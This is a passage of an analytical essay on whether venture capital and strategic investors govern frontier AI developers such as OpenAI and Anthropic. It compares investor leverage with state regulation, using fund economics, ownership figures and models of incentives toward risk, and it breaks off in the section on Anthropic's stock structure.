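# Venture capital as a governance actor in AI: investor influence over frontier developers compared with state regulation

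## How venture capital works, and when an investor can be said to govern

Venture capital is money that professional investors put into young private companies in return for part ownership. It funded the early years of much of the software industry, and more recently it has helped fund frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Frontier developers spend far more than they earn in their early years, so they repeatedly return to investors for money. Those investors may gain some say over what the company builds, how fast it releases its models and how carefully it tests them first. Governments try to shape the same decisions through law. Comparing the two kinds of influence requires understanding how investors gain theirs, which depends on how their funds work.

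### Inside a venture fund

A venture fund is a pool of money with an end date. Limited partners (pension funds, university endowments, insurers and wealthy families) supply nearly all of the money. They promise a sum at the start and leave the decisions to a managing firm, such as Sequoia Capital or Andreessen Horowitz, which picks the companies, negotiates the terms and sits on the boards. Contracts vary, but the firm commonly gets a yearly fee of about 2% of the fund and about a fifth of any profit.

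Suppose limited partners commit $500 million and the firm sells the fund's holdings for $1.5 billion. The firm keeps about $200 million of the $1 billion profit, and the limited partners get back about $1.3 billion. If the holdings had sold for only $500 million, the firm would have earned only its fees. Most companies in a typical fund return little, so a few large successes have to make up for the rest, which is one reason fund managers accept a lot of risk.

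A venture fund usually lasts about ten years, sometimes with a short extension. The firm managing it buys stakes in companies in the first few years, then spends the rest of the term helping them and looking for an exit, usually a stock-market listing or an acquisition, that lets it sell those stakes. Until then the gains exist only on paper. According to Newcomer's *AI Mania Pushes the VC Megafund Model to Its Limits*, a newsletter report from October 2026, many limited partners, the investors who supply a fund's money, have large paper gains but have received little cash over the past decade, and cannot keep committing money to ever larger funds. A managing firm that wants to raise its next fund therefore has its own reasons to want its companies to list or sell.

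When a fund buys into a company, it seldom gets the same stock as the founders. *Startup Governance* (Pollman, 2019), a legal study of venture-backed companies, describes the usual arrangement, in which founders hold common stock, employees hold common stock or options, and investors buy successive rounds of convertible preferred stock, each with its own terms. "Preferred" means that investors get paid first if someone buys the company, and "convertible" means that they can swap their shares for common stock when that pays better. For example, a fund might put in $20 million for a fifth of a company, with the right to its money back first. If the company sells for $50 million, a fifth would be worth only $10 million, so the fund takes its $20 million instead. If the company sells for $500 million, the fund converts and takes $100 million. The two choices are worth the same at a sale price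 of $100 million, and below that price the fund and the founders can want different things from the sale.

Investors also rarely provide all the money a company will need at once. They supply it in rounds, a practice known as staged financing, so that later funding can depend on results or on changes the investors have asked for. A founder whose cash will run out in nine months has a strong reason to listen to investors who might provide more.

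Venture investors receive control rights in return for their money, meaning legal powers over the company's decisions. A fund may have the right to name a director, and the terms of preferred stock often bar the company from selling itself, or from issuing stock that ranks ahead of the investors', without their consent. Pollman points out that a board seat gives a venture investor an awkward dual role. The firm is one of the owners whom the managers are supposed to serve, but its partner on the board acts on behalf of shareholders generally. American courts have required startup directors to maximise value for the holders of common stock, which the fund mostly does not own. Pollman argues that such tensions multiply as a company grows, since every round adds owners who paid a different price and hold different rights.

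### Funds, suppliers, states and the public

Ordinary venture funds could not have financed frontier AI. Newcomer describes how firms including Menlo Ventures, Lightspeed and ICONIQ had to find more capital to invest as much as Anthropic was asking for. They raised new funds, urged limited partners to invest alongside them, and in some cases marketed special-purpose vehicles, which are entities set up to hold a single investment. Even so, other kinds of investor ended up with larger stakes.

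Strategic investors, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, are companies that invest partly for business reasons. Sharma and O'Connor, co-heads of venture capital at the investment bank William Blair, note that strategic investors' money often comes with agreements on computing power and on how the developer will bring its products to market. In *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, the technology columnist Siegler (2026) reads these four companies' stakes as hedges in case their own AI work falls behind, and as a way to counter similar deals by competitors. He also thinks the stakes stop short of control only because a controlling stake would raise red flags. This is a guess about motive, and a developer may have its own reasons for keeping a supplier from taking control.

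Sovereign wealth funds invest a state's money. Sharma and O'Connor describe them as patient, less concerned than other investors about short-term falls in value, and interested in national and economic goals as well as profit. Singapore's GIC has backed Anthropic, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has backed OpenAI.

Some stock-market investors buy into a company before it lists. Sharma and O'Connor use the term "crossover investors" for large managers of public shares that join late private rounds and bring the stock market's ideas about price with them. Others buy after the listing. These public shareholders include pension savers, day traders and index funds, which buy a stock simply because it belongs to an index. They negotiate no terms and can sell at any moment. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever*, Anthropic's Nasdaq listing on 19 November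 2026 gave ordinary investors their first chance to invest directly in a stand-alone frontier developer. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) relayed an estimate that index-tracking funds would buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year.

These differences affect influence more than the amount invested does. A venture partner with a board seat hears about problems early and has limited time, because the fund must eventually return money to its investors. A cloud company can lose money on its shares and still profit overall from the computing it sells to the developer. An index fund manager cannot threaten to sell while the company remains in the index.

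### Who owns OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is still private. When OpenAI completed its restructuring in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business, held about 26% of it, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long-term AGI mission*. OpenAI's *Our structure* reports that Microsoft holds roughly 27% and that current and former employees and investors hold the remaining 47%. That last figure combines venture firms with staff, so it doesn't show any one firm's stake.

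OpenAI has since sold many shares. Its 27 February announcement, *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), lists $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from the chip company Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank. Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the round had reached $122 billion by March, at a valuation of $852 billion. That valuation includes the new money, so the buyers in the round got about 14% of the company between them, and Amazon's share, if it pays in full, is just under 6%. If Microsoft and the Foundation bought nothing and OpenAI issued no other stock, their holdings would have fallen to about 23% and 22%.

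A further round in November 2026, at a $1.25 trillion valuation, was too small to change this much, but it drew several kinds of investor. Nairametrics lists the venture firms Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz, the asset manager T. Rowe Price, the investment firm Coatue, SoftBank, and a group of investors from the United Arab Emirates. A bdnews24 report, *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), names MGX as a participant.

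The figures for Anthropic are newer and firmer because a company that lists has to publish them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, cites the final prospectus for holdings of 14.6% for Amazon and 13.4% for Google, all in non-voting stock. Amazon also owns notes that could in principle convert into more shares. Full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%, but the notes convert only while its stake is at or below 12%, and Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the listing.

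Amazon's stake was 14.6% or about 11%, depending on which shares are counted. The 14.6% is its share of the stock already issued. At the offering price, Amazon's shares were worth about $161 billion, or about 11% of the $1.5 trillion at which most reports valued the company. That valuation also counts employees' options and restricted shares.

Anthropic's seven co-founders own about 10% of the company by value, according to Khaleej Times, and they keep most of the ordinary voting power through a special share that carries no claim on profits. The newsletter Newcomer reported in October 2026 that no venture firm owned more than 2% of Anthropic, citing investor documents and half a dozen people with knowledge of the funding rounds. One of those people said Anthropic had told investors it wanted to keep venture firms below that level so that no single investor would have outsized control.

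The prospectus cannot settle the matter, since it does not name holders below 5% unless they are selling, but press estimates of individual stakes fit the report. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO* collected several of them:

| Investor | Period of investment | Reported sum invested | Reported value of stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICONIQ Capital | 2025 | $6 billion | $17 billion |
| Menlo Ventures | since 2023 | $1 billion | $14 billion |
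| Spark Capital | 2023 to 2026 | $777 million | $7 billion |
| Coatue Management | since 2025 | $4.75 billion | not reported |
| GIC | since 2025 | $4.5 billion | not reported |
| Sequoia Capital | 2026 | $3 billion | not reported |

At the offering price, ICONIQ's $17 billion stake would be between 1.1% and 1.5% of the company, depending on whether employees' options are counted. The $17 billion estimate probably dates from before the listing, when the shares cost less. If so, the true percentage is a little higher. Menlo's reported stake is worth about fourteen times what it paid and ICONIQ's less than three times, so the two firms may view a bad year at the company very differently.

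At both developers, the largest outside holders of stock are companies that also sell them computing power. As suppliers, these companies can have leverage over a developer even if their stock carries no votes. Anthropic has committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon over the coming years, whether or not it uses the capacity, and about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud companies' marketplaces. Lichtenberg also reports that Anthropic has warned buyers of its stock that these partners may put their own computing needs, or those of rival developers they have invested in, ahead of Anthropic's.

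### When investing becomes governing

None of this yet shows that anybody governs anybody. To govern, in the sense needed for a comparison with the state, is to steer another's conduct with some means of making it stick. A columnist who tells Anthropic what to do is steering, or trying to, without the means. A passive holder of a large block of shares may have the means and no wish to steer. An investor governs a developer when three things are true:

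1. Leverage: the investor holds something the developer would find costly to lose or to go against, such as a vote, a veto, the next round of money or a supply of chips.
2. Direction: the investor uses that leverage to press for a particular conduct, which could be a faster release as easily as a slower one.
3. Effect: the developer's conduct changes as a result, so that it does something it would otherwise not have done.

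A veto on a sale is a fairly easy case of an investor governing a company. A fund might own preferred stock whose terms forbid the company to sell itself without the fund's consent. A larger rival makes an offer that the founders want to accept, but the fund refuses and the deal falls through. The fund's leverage is a contract that a court would enforce. The direction of its influence is clear, and so is the effect, because the founders had already agreed to the sale. The case stays fairly easy even if the fund never formally refuses. If the founders drop the talks because they know what the fund thinks of the buyer, the fund's power has still changed their decision.

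In this example, the fund governs the sale. Its veto gives it no say over whether the company checks a new model for dangerous abilities before release, except perhaps when the prospective buyer would scrap those checks. Describing investors as "having control" tends to blur the difference between these decisions. An investor can govern one decision and have no say in another, so the tests have to be applied to one kind of conduct at a time.

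A partner at a venture firm that holds 1% of a frontier developer and has no board seat might publish an essay urging AI companies to slow down when their safety tests lag. If the developer postpones a model three months later, the investor has not governed on these facts alone. The partner had little to threaten with and threatened nothing, and the developer may have postponed for unrelated reasons, such as a failed test, a shortage of chips or a competitor's delay.

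The case is harder to classify if the firm is likely to lead the developer's next round. The firm then has real leverage, and the founders might well read the essay as a hint about terms. The essay counts as direction if the firm meant, or let the founders understand, that its money depended on their taking the advice. If the firm writes in a letter that it will stay out of the next round unless an outside body tests the model first, it is clearly trying to direct the developer, and it remains only to show that the letter had an effect.

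The effect is usually the hardest of the three to establish, because it depends on what the company would have done without the investor's influence. Board minutes or emails may show what the company had planned before the investor spoke, and timing helps a little. Comparing the company with similar ones that lack such an investor is subject to selection bias, because investors who like caution choose cautious companies. Those companies might have been just as careful with other investors.

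For years, Newcomer says, venture firms passed on Anthropic because they feared that its unusual structure and its fixation on safety over commercialisation made it a bad bet. Withholding money is a classic form of leverage over a young company, but these refusals did not govern Anthropic. A firm that declines to invest has not necessarily asked for anything, and Anthropic kept its structure and found other backers. When the big firms declined, Sound Ventures invested $35 million and Factorial Funds $50 million, neither of them among the largest venture firms.

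Investors as a group help decide which developers exist, and that could matter more than anything one of them says to a board. Without its other backers, Anthropic might have dropped its structure or gone under, and founders elsewhere may have changed their pitches in response to such refusals. This is a fair objection to so strict a definition of governance, and the selection of companies by capital deserves attention in its own right, but it is different from steering them. A market can weed out cautious companies without any investor wanting that outcome or being able to reverse it, and nobody can hold a market to account as they can a director or a minister. If every influence on a developer counted as governance, investors would govern by definition, and the claim that they do would not help a policymaker decide whether to rely on them.

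### Nadeem's claim

*Steering the Singularity* (Nadeem, 2026), published in *International Business Research*, is the fullest academic statement of the view that venture capital governs. It calls venture capital "a governance mechanism" and argues that incentives, control rights and the length of time for which investors commit their money systematically shape the safety practices that developers document, their transparency norms and how fast they release models. Nadeem sorts investors by stance into four types: the Accelerator, the Guardian, the Neutral Investor and the Bridge Builder. He sees a conflict between investment models built for speed and the patient stewardship that frontier AI calls for, and the labels Accelerator and Guardian seem to mark its two ends. He proposes combining public policy and private investment to align the flow of capital with safety.

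Nadeem compared OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft and Scale AI, which supplies data for training models. For each, he gathered public information on how it evaluates models, stages their release, submits to audits and discloses what it finds. He considered the results alongside international surveys on productivity, jobs and readiness for AI. He acknowledges that this yields a conceptual framework and testable propositions, not causal estimates.

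That candour is hard to reconcile with the verb "shapes". The public record can show that a company stages its releases, but not that an investor is the reason, which is what the claim is about. The choice of companies makes the inference harder still. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, and Microsoft and Nvidia have been publicly traded for decades and are themselves among the largest strategic investors in AI. If their safety practices differ from those of OpenAI and Anthropic, venture capital is only one of many possible explanations, along with size, line of business, founders' beliefs and regulators' attention.

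The typology has a narrower use: it describes what an investor wants, which is part of establishing direction. It does not cover leverage or effect. A Guardian with half a percent of the stock and no board seat may change nothing, while a Neutral Investor with no view on AI safety could change a great deal by insisting on a quick listing. Nadeem's evidence therefore supports a plausible but untested hypothesis that investors' incentives, powers and time horizons affect how developers handle safety. Testing it would require cases in which an investor made a specific request and the record shows what the developer did next.

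### State regulation

State regulation means binding public rules on developers that public bodies can enforce. The rules apply to every company that falls within their terms, whether or not it wants the state's money, and a company that breaks them risks a penalty or a ban. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company could not sell its shares until the statement it had filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, took effect, and that the Commission had neither approved nor disapproved of the shares. This rule exists to inform buyers of stock and does not directly make models safe, so regulation, like investment, has to be judged by the conduct it affects. A government that buys shares in a developer through a sovereign wealth fund acts as an investor rather than a regulator, with whatever leverage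 its stake or its contracts provide. If no public body can enforce a developer's promise to a government, the promise is a voluntary commitment rather than regulation, even if a minister announces it. The tests of leverage, direction and effect also apply to statutes, and a law that no one enforces, or that orders companies to do what they already do, fails the test of effect.

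## Do investors gain from risk or from safety?

Whether an investor with leverage over a developer is more likely to press for caution or for risk depends on how the investor makes money. In the standard academic account, which economists developed in the 1990s, venture capitalists monitor founders to stop them from wasting other people's money. Broughman and Wansley (2023), in *Risk-Seeking Governance*, argue that this account gets attitudes to risk backwards, and that venture capitalists are usually the ones who want more risk.

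### The investor as monitor

The monitoring account starts from two problems. Before a fund invests, it knows less than the founders about the company's quality, and afterwards the founders may slack or spend the money on perks. Funds protect themselves by leaving founders with a large stake, supplying only enough cash for the next year or two, buying preferred stock and taking board seats. If a founder still performs badly, they hire someone else to run the company. William Sahlman, who set out the core of the theory in 1990, warned that because preferred stock pays out first, a founder may gain from a gamble that the investors would dislike. He argued that active investors would keep such gambles in check.

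If investors do behave this way, a developer's board includes people with a reason to ask difficult questions. But they would be protecting their own money, and under the theory they have no special reason to object to a danger that affects only other people.

Law professors Broughman and Wansley gather evidence that the monitoring has weakened. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startup boards that investors controlled after a company's first large funding round fell from 37.3% to 10.1%. In the mid-1990s, about 40% of founding chief executives lost the job within forty months. Among companies that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, only about 15% had replaced their founder within four years. The venture firms behind FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, took no board seats and did not know it was stealing billions of dollars from its customers.

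The usual explanation is that funds have so much money to invest in promising founders that they compete by offering them more freedom. Broughman and Wansley think this is only part of the explanation. If monitoring makes a company more valuable, a fund could keep its board seats and compete by paying more for the stock, which ought to suit the founders too. Some founders evidently prefer freedom and protection to a higher price, and Broughman and Wansley attribute this preference to who bears the risk.

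### The risk-seeking argument

Their argument has four premises.

1. Most of a fund's gains come from a few companies. Chris Dixon, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, published data from a large limited partner in which about 6% of investments produced about 60% of the returns. The most successful funds had more losing investments than the others.
2. The managing firm shares in a fund's profits but not in its losses, so a wider spread of outcomes tends to raise its pay.
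3. Funds and their limited partners can spread their losses. A fund holds many companies, and a pension fund or endowment usually keeps only a small part of its money in venture capital.
4. Founders cannot spread theirs. Most of a founder's wealth and working life is tied up in one company, and even someone worth $100 million on paper might like to turn some of it into cash.

A fund will therefore often want a gamble that the founder would rather avoid. A contract can't solve this, because nobody can specify in advance which gambles the company should take. Instead, according to Broughman and Wansley, the two sides strike an unspoken bargain. The founder pursues very fast growth, and in return the fund lets the founder keep the job through difficult periods, sell some shares early, and have a soft landing if the company fails. Founders will trust a fund to keep its side only if it has a reputation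 for doing so, which is why venture firms advertise themselves as founder-friendly.

The professors illustrate the bargain with a hypothetical startup that needs $20 million over two rounds. A cautious plan leads to a sale for $12 million to $75 million, with an average of $33 million. A bold plan leaves the company worthless half the time but has a higher average value of $50 million. If everyone holds common stock, a founder who dislikes risk chooses the cautious plan. If the investors hold preferred stock that entitles them to their $20 million back first and then a share of the rest, the cautious plan often leaves the founder with little or nothing, so she switches to the bold one.

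The founder's stake is then worth $30 million on average, but she dislikes risk so much that she would trade the stake for a guaranteed $12.75 million. Suppose the fund offers to buy $2 million of her shares at a fair price if the company is doing well by the second round. Her average payout stays the same, but the offer raises the stake's value to her to about $15.2 million. The fund loses nothing on average, and it can spread the risk she sheds. Broughman and Wansley chose numbers that make her choice between a friendly fund and a monitoring one close, and they acknowledge that other numbers would give other answers.

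The bold plan in this example is also the more valuable one. Persuading a founder to take it isn't wrong in itself, and many useful companies began as gambles. It becomes a problem when some of the harm falls on people who aren't part of the deal. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a partner at the venture firm Greylock, advises fast-growing startups to neglect long-term risks that don't threaten their immediate survival. When the chief executive of the insurance startup Zenefits planned to hire 20 sales representatives, a director from Andreessen Horowitz told him to aim for five times as many. Zenefits knowingly let unlicensed salespeople act as insurance brokers. The hiring target may not have caused this, but it is the kind of pressure the theory describes. Vanderbilt Law School's *Why Have Venture Capitalists Become So Founder-Friendly?* adds that employees who hold stock have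 few ways to reduce their exposure to such strategies, whereas early outside investors can diversify.

Broughman and Wansley call a strategy high-risk if it makes the company's returns more volatile, whether or not it is dangerous. A laboratory that spends ten years on safe AI without selling anything is a very risky investment but may endanger nobody, while another might earn steady money from a model that helps criminals. The four premises support the claim that funds like volatile returns. The conclusion that funds make frontier AI more dangerous also depends on the volatile strategies being the dangerous ones. Competition makes that plausible, since a developer can reach the market sooner by testing less, but Broughman and Wansley's main cases come from ride-hailing, office rental, insurance and cryptocurrency.

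### An invented fund

Suppose a $500 million fund puts $20 million into each of 25 companies. In the careful version, 20 companies return 1.5 times the fund's investment and five return nothing. In the bold version, one company returns 100 times the investment and the rest return nothing.

| | Careful fund | Bold fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that return nothing | 5 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Total proceeds | $600 million | $2 billion |
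| Managing firm's fifth of the profit | $20 million | $300 million |
| Limited partners receive | $580 million | $1.7 billion |

The comparison favors the bold fund because it assumes that one of the fund's companies succeeds. If each bold company has a 4% chance of returning 100 times its money and otherwise returns nothing, a fund of 25 has one winner on average, but about 36% of such funds have none and lose everything. Limited partners who invest in many funds can tolerate that risk.

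The managing firm has its own reason to be bold. If each company's chance were only 1.2%, the bold fund would bring in $600 million on average, the same as the careful one. But the firm's average share of the profit would be about $94 million instead of $20 million, because it collects in the good outcomes and pays nothing back in the bad ones. The difference comes from the limited partners, whose average falls from $580 million to about $506 million. A firm that loses an entire fund will struggle to raise another, which must restrain it to some extent.

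Now suppose that each bold company also has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm to third parties. The average harm is $1 billion per company and $25 billion across the portfolio, more than twelve times the $2 billion the fund brings in. There is about a 22% chance that at least one company causes such a disaster. The table doesn't include this harm. If a disaster bankrupts the company that caused it, the fund loses whatever it would have earned from that company, which lowers its average proceeds by $20 million, or 1%. Victims could sue, but a company can't pay out more than it has, and its shareholders don't ordinarily owe the rest.

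A hypothetical precaution would remove the danger but cut the fund's proceeds by 5%, or $100 million. On average, it would save the public $25 billion and the fund $20 million, so managers who looked only at returns would turn it down.

Hardly any startups could do $100 billion of damage, and the 1% probability is hypothetical. But the gap between private and public costs would exist even if only one company in the portfolio were that dangerous. A 1% chance of $100 billion in damage is an expected harm to outsiders of $1 billion, fifty times what the fund invested in that company.

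### Why investors might still want safety

Some of that harm might reach investors, because safety may help sell AI. A bank that lets a model work on its customers' records wants one that won't leak them, and will probably pay for it. Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on 'AI safety'* presents the company's safety focus as an advantage. Anthropic's sales have not suffered. Its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to about $81 billion in October 2026, according to VCCircle's *Anthropic's $1.5 tn debut rewrites venture capital rules; Menlo, Spark win big*.

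That growth shows that a developer can stress safety and still sell a great deal, but customers may have bought the models because they were useful, not because they were safe. Customers pay mainly for safety that protects them. The bank gains little if its supplier makes it harder for a stranger to build a weapon, because the bank bears only a tiny part of that danger. Trust gives a developer a commercial reason to prevent leaks, errors and scandals, but a much weaker one to spend money preventing the kind of harm in the invented example.

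A disaster at one company could also hurt the rest of a fund's portfolio through new laws, frightened customers or falling share prices. Broughman and Wansley accept a version of this, noting that venture capitalists earn their pay entirely from venture investments and so are exposed to shocks that hit the whole industry. Suppose a disaster at any of the other 24 companies in the invented fund would halve the price of the winner. That would add roughly $210 million to the fund's average loss, and the $100 million precaution would now be worth buying. A precaution that cost the fund $500 million would still not be worth buying, although it would save the public fifty times that amount.

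So this objection can change what an investor wants, at least for cheaper precautions. Sequoia, Coatue and MGX have put money into both OpenAI and Anthropic, and KSL's *From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic* lists OpenAI among ICONIQ's investments too. Investors with stakes in competing developers have a lot to lose from a backlash against the whole industry. But they can't prevent a disaster at a developer they don't influence, and they may have sold their shares before one happens. An accident at a rival could even send customers to a developer that seems safer.

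The most diversified owners are pension funds and other institutions that hold a little of almost everything. Broughman and Wansley treat this diversification as a reason to welcome risk. Their reasoning holds for the failure of a single startup, but harm to the whole economy lowers the value of most of these owners' holdings at once.

Suppose a pension fund supplied a tenth of the invented fund's money and owns 0.1% of all the assets in the economy, and that half of any harm takes the form of lower asset values. The pension fund earns $112 million more from the bold fund than from the careful one and loses $12.5 million on average through damage to its other holdings, so it still prefers the bold fund. If it owned 1% of the economy's assets, it would lose $125 million on average and prefer the careful one. The objection is sound in principle, but it matters only for an enormous owner, and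 even that owner loses money from a death only to the extent that the death lowers asset prices. Such an owner is also usually a limited partner or an index fund, and neither ordinarily has a say in how a developer tests its models.

### Whom investors have chosen to fund

Newcomer's account of the venture firms that passed on Anthropic could be read as evidence that investors dislike safety itself. 20VC's *Anj Midha on Investing $300M into Anthropic* (2026), a podcast interview with an early investor, reports that 21 of 22 firms declined.

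However, a count of refusals doesn't show the reasons for them, and other accounts suggest more ordinary reasons. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO is a win for venture* reports that some firms balked at how much capital the business needed. Before Menlo Ventures first invested in early 2023, Anthropic was asking for a multibillion-dollar valuation with no revenue. It was too young for Menlo's growth fund and too expensive for its venture fund, but Menlo made a small investment from the venture fund anyway. Singh reports in *Anthropic's $1.33 trillion IPO puts early investors in line for gains* that several venture firms were more focused on OpenAI. Needing so much money before it had sold anything would have put off many investors, whatever the company's views on safety.

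Some investors were drawn to Anthropic's safety work. Singh describes early rounds dominated by individuals, including some associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, led the first round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Sam Bankman-Fried, then chief executive of FTX, led a $580 million round in 2022. In 2023, Spark Capital became the first venture firm to lead a round, at the urging of one of its partners, Yasmin Razavi. Until then, the investors who most clearly valued Anthropic's safety research were mostly individuals, who, unlike venture firms, did not have to return money to a fund's backers within ten years.

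Two firms that had declined to invest in Anthropic later changed their minds. ICONIQ passed on a round in early 2025, decided two months later that this was a mistake, and put $3 billion into the next round. Its previous record was $455 million. Sequoia passed at lower prices and first invested in early 2026, after a change of leadership, at a valuation of $380 billion, more than eighty times the valuation at which Spark had led an earlier round. Anthropic still called itself a safety company and was still a public benefit corporation, whose directors must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. Its revenue had changed most. The firms may have seen the structure as an obstacle to large returns and stopped objecting once those returns were in sight, though Sequoia's new leaders may have had a different view of AI.

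These later bets support the premise about outliers but fit less well with the one about spreading losses. Menlo's billion-dollar investment in Anthropic is the largest it has ever made in one company, and at the offering price the stake was worth about $23 billion. VCCircle reports that $750 million of Menlo's money came through a special-purpose vehicle, so the limited partners who joined it were investing in a single company. Lightspeed invested more than $3 billion for a stake that Mint puts at just under 2% and VCCircle at just over 2%. A firm with that much in one developer is less like the holder of 25 lottery tickets, and an accident there would hurt it badly. Menlo's Matt Murphy told Mint that investing a lot of capital at high risk is generally not the best formula in venture, and that the practice is now rampant. Concentration might make these firms more careful about safety, or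 it might only make them more anxious to sell their stakes.

Founders' reluctance is also harder to find in frontier AI than in Broughman and Wansley's model, where founders hold back because they fear losing their own money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he fears the technology. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that on the day of the listing he promised to pace training and deployment for as long as safety required, and that the shares still closed 17% above the offering price. Buyers may have approved of the promise, doubted it or ignored it. They may also have thought the company was moving fast enough already, since the same article cites the nonprofit Model Evaluation and Threat Research's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. Letting founders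 sell some shares early would not overcome a fear of the technology, so a fund that wanted such a founder to move faster would need some other form of leverage.

Investors have also funded research laboratories before they had a commercial product. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by The Economist of 29 independent research laboratories, or "neolabs", that researchers founded within two years. Together they raised $23 billion, and fewer than 35% had released anything commercial. The totals depend heavily on which companies are counted. *The Rise of the NeoLab*, from the venture firm Radical Ventures, reports that more than 40 laboratories raised $40 billion over three years. Etzioni, in *The Virgin Unicorns*, counts only 12 companies, each worth over a billion dollars, and puts the total at about $30 billion, more than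 half of it for Project Prometheus, which Jeff Bezos co-founded.

Safe Superintelligence is the best case for the view that safety need not deter investors. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two others in June 2024, and the company states on its website that its one goal and one product is a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion within four months and later reached a reported valuation of $32 billion. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) describes it as a lab with no product. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. Sequoia had earlier declined to invest in Anthropic.

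In July 2026 Nvidia invested a further $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI laboratory, according to a source cited in *Nvidia to invest $5 billion in Ilya Sutskever's AI startup, source says* (Seetharaman, 2026). Nvidia said only that the investment was substantial. Its stated reasons concerned research, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*. It had seen some of the laboratory's closely guarded work, and the two companies would develop computing platforms together. Nvidia also sells the chips that the laboratory will use to increase its computing power tenfold.

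It is hard to tell from this whether anyone was paying for safety. Etzioni thinks investors in such companies are pricing the founders' CVs in the hope of finding another OpenAI. He notes that early-stage investors aim for ten times their money, and most of his 12 companies will probably return nothing. Their combined valuation is $127 billion, so a single winner would have to be worth about $1.3 trillion to provide that return across the group. This is the reasoning of the invented bold fund on a larger scale. A safety mission doesn't deter investors if the company might be worth a trillion dollars, and this evidence suggests that they neither avoid safety on principle nor pay extra for it. The record of who got funded supports Broughman and Wansley's first premise much better than the claim that venture capital selects against caution.

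Etzioni also compares these companies with biotechnology startups, which spend years on research before they can sell anything. Biotech investors release their money in instalments tied to scientific results, whereas the backers of the new laboratories, he writes, provide it in one large round. An investor who pays everything up front has little money left to withhold, whether it wants the laboratory to hurry or to be careful.

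## Votes, board seats and companies built to limit their investors

Once investors have put in their money, they have to rely on the rights that came with their stock. These rights are similar in most venture-backed companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic each designed their own way to raise money without giving investors the usual say.

### What an investor normally buys

Shareholders vote on only a few things, such as who sits on the board, whether to merge with another company and whether to change the charter, the company's founding legal document. Preferred stock usually votes as if its owner had swapped it for common stock, so a fund that bought a fifth of a company casts a fifth of the votes. The board makes most other big decisions, including hiring and dismissing the chief executive, approving the budget and agreeing the terms of the next funding round. One seat on a board of five can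 therefore give a fund more influence than a fifth of the shareholder votes, and funds that lead a large early round often bargain for one.

Preferred shareholders normally hold a veto as a group over a sale of the company or a large loan, and the holders of a majority of their stock decide whether to consent. If five funds each own a fifth of that stock, any three can block a takeover, but one fund alone cannot.

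Information rights oblige the company to send accounts and budgets to investors above a certain size. A fund with these rights will see how much the company spent last quarter, but it won't learn that a new model helped a tester break into a computer network unless it bargained for safety reports or has a partner on the board who hears about the test. As a director, that partner owes a duty to the company and may not be free to tell the fund everything.

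These rights would be of little help to a fund that wanted a slower launch. It could raise the matter at the board, where it might have one vote in five, or wait until the company needed money again. Most of the rights also end when a company goes public, because preferred stock normally converts into common stock and the contracts behind board seats and information rights usually lapse.

### OpenAI's capped returns

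OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so OpenAI had no stock to sell when its research needed more money than donors would give. In 2019 it set up for-profit companies under the nonprofit, moved employees into them and sold investors a limited share of the profits. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter, sets out the terms. Investors agreed to cap their profits at up to 100 times their investment. The partnership agreement put the nonprofit's charitable purposes ahead of profit. OpenAI also promised that licences to artificial general intelligence, which it defined as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, would benefit the nonprofit and humanity, not the investors. Its website advised investors to think of their money as something like a donation.

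The cap was loose enough that an investor who put in $10 million could still make $1 billion, and until then would want everything an ordinary shareholder wants, including gambles. In the invented bold fund, the one successful company returned 100 times the investment, so a cap at that level would not have reduced the fund's returns. Microsoft had put in $13 billion, and the Harvard chapter calculates that OpenAI would have had to become one of the world's largest companies before the cap limited anyone's profits. At the November 2026 valuation, Microsoft's stake of roughly 23% was worth about 22 times its investment. OpenAI had already replaced the capped interests with ordinary stock in its October 2025 restructuring.

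The nonprofit's board was the stronger limit. Its directors owed their duty to the charity's purposes. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, describe them as self-perpetuating, meaning they chose their own successors, so investors elected none of them. The directors could dismiss the chief executive without any investor's consent, as they did with Sam Altman in November 2023 before taking him back within days. Investors could also do little if the directors neglected the mission. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, typically only a nonprofit's own directors and the state attorney general can sue over this.

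### Anthropic's five classes of stock

Anthropic's seven co-founders left OpenAI in 2020 and set up Anthropic as a for-profit company from the start. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), an account by the company's legal advisers, they wanted a legal design that would commit Anthropic to safety while letting investors earn profits.

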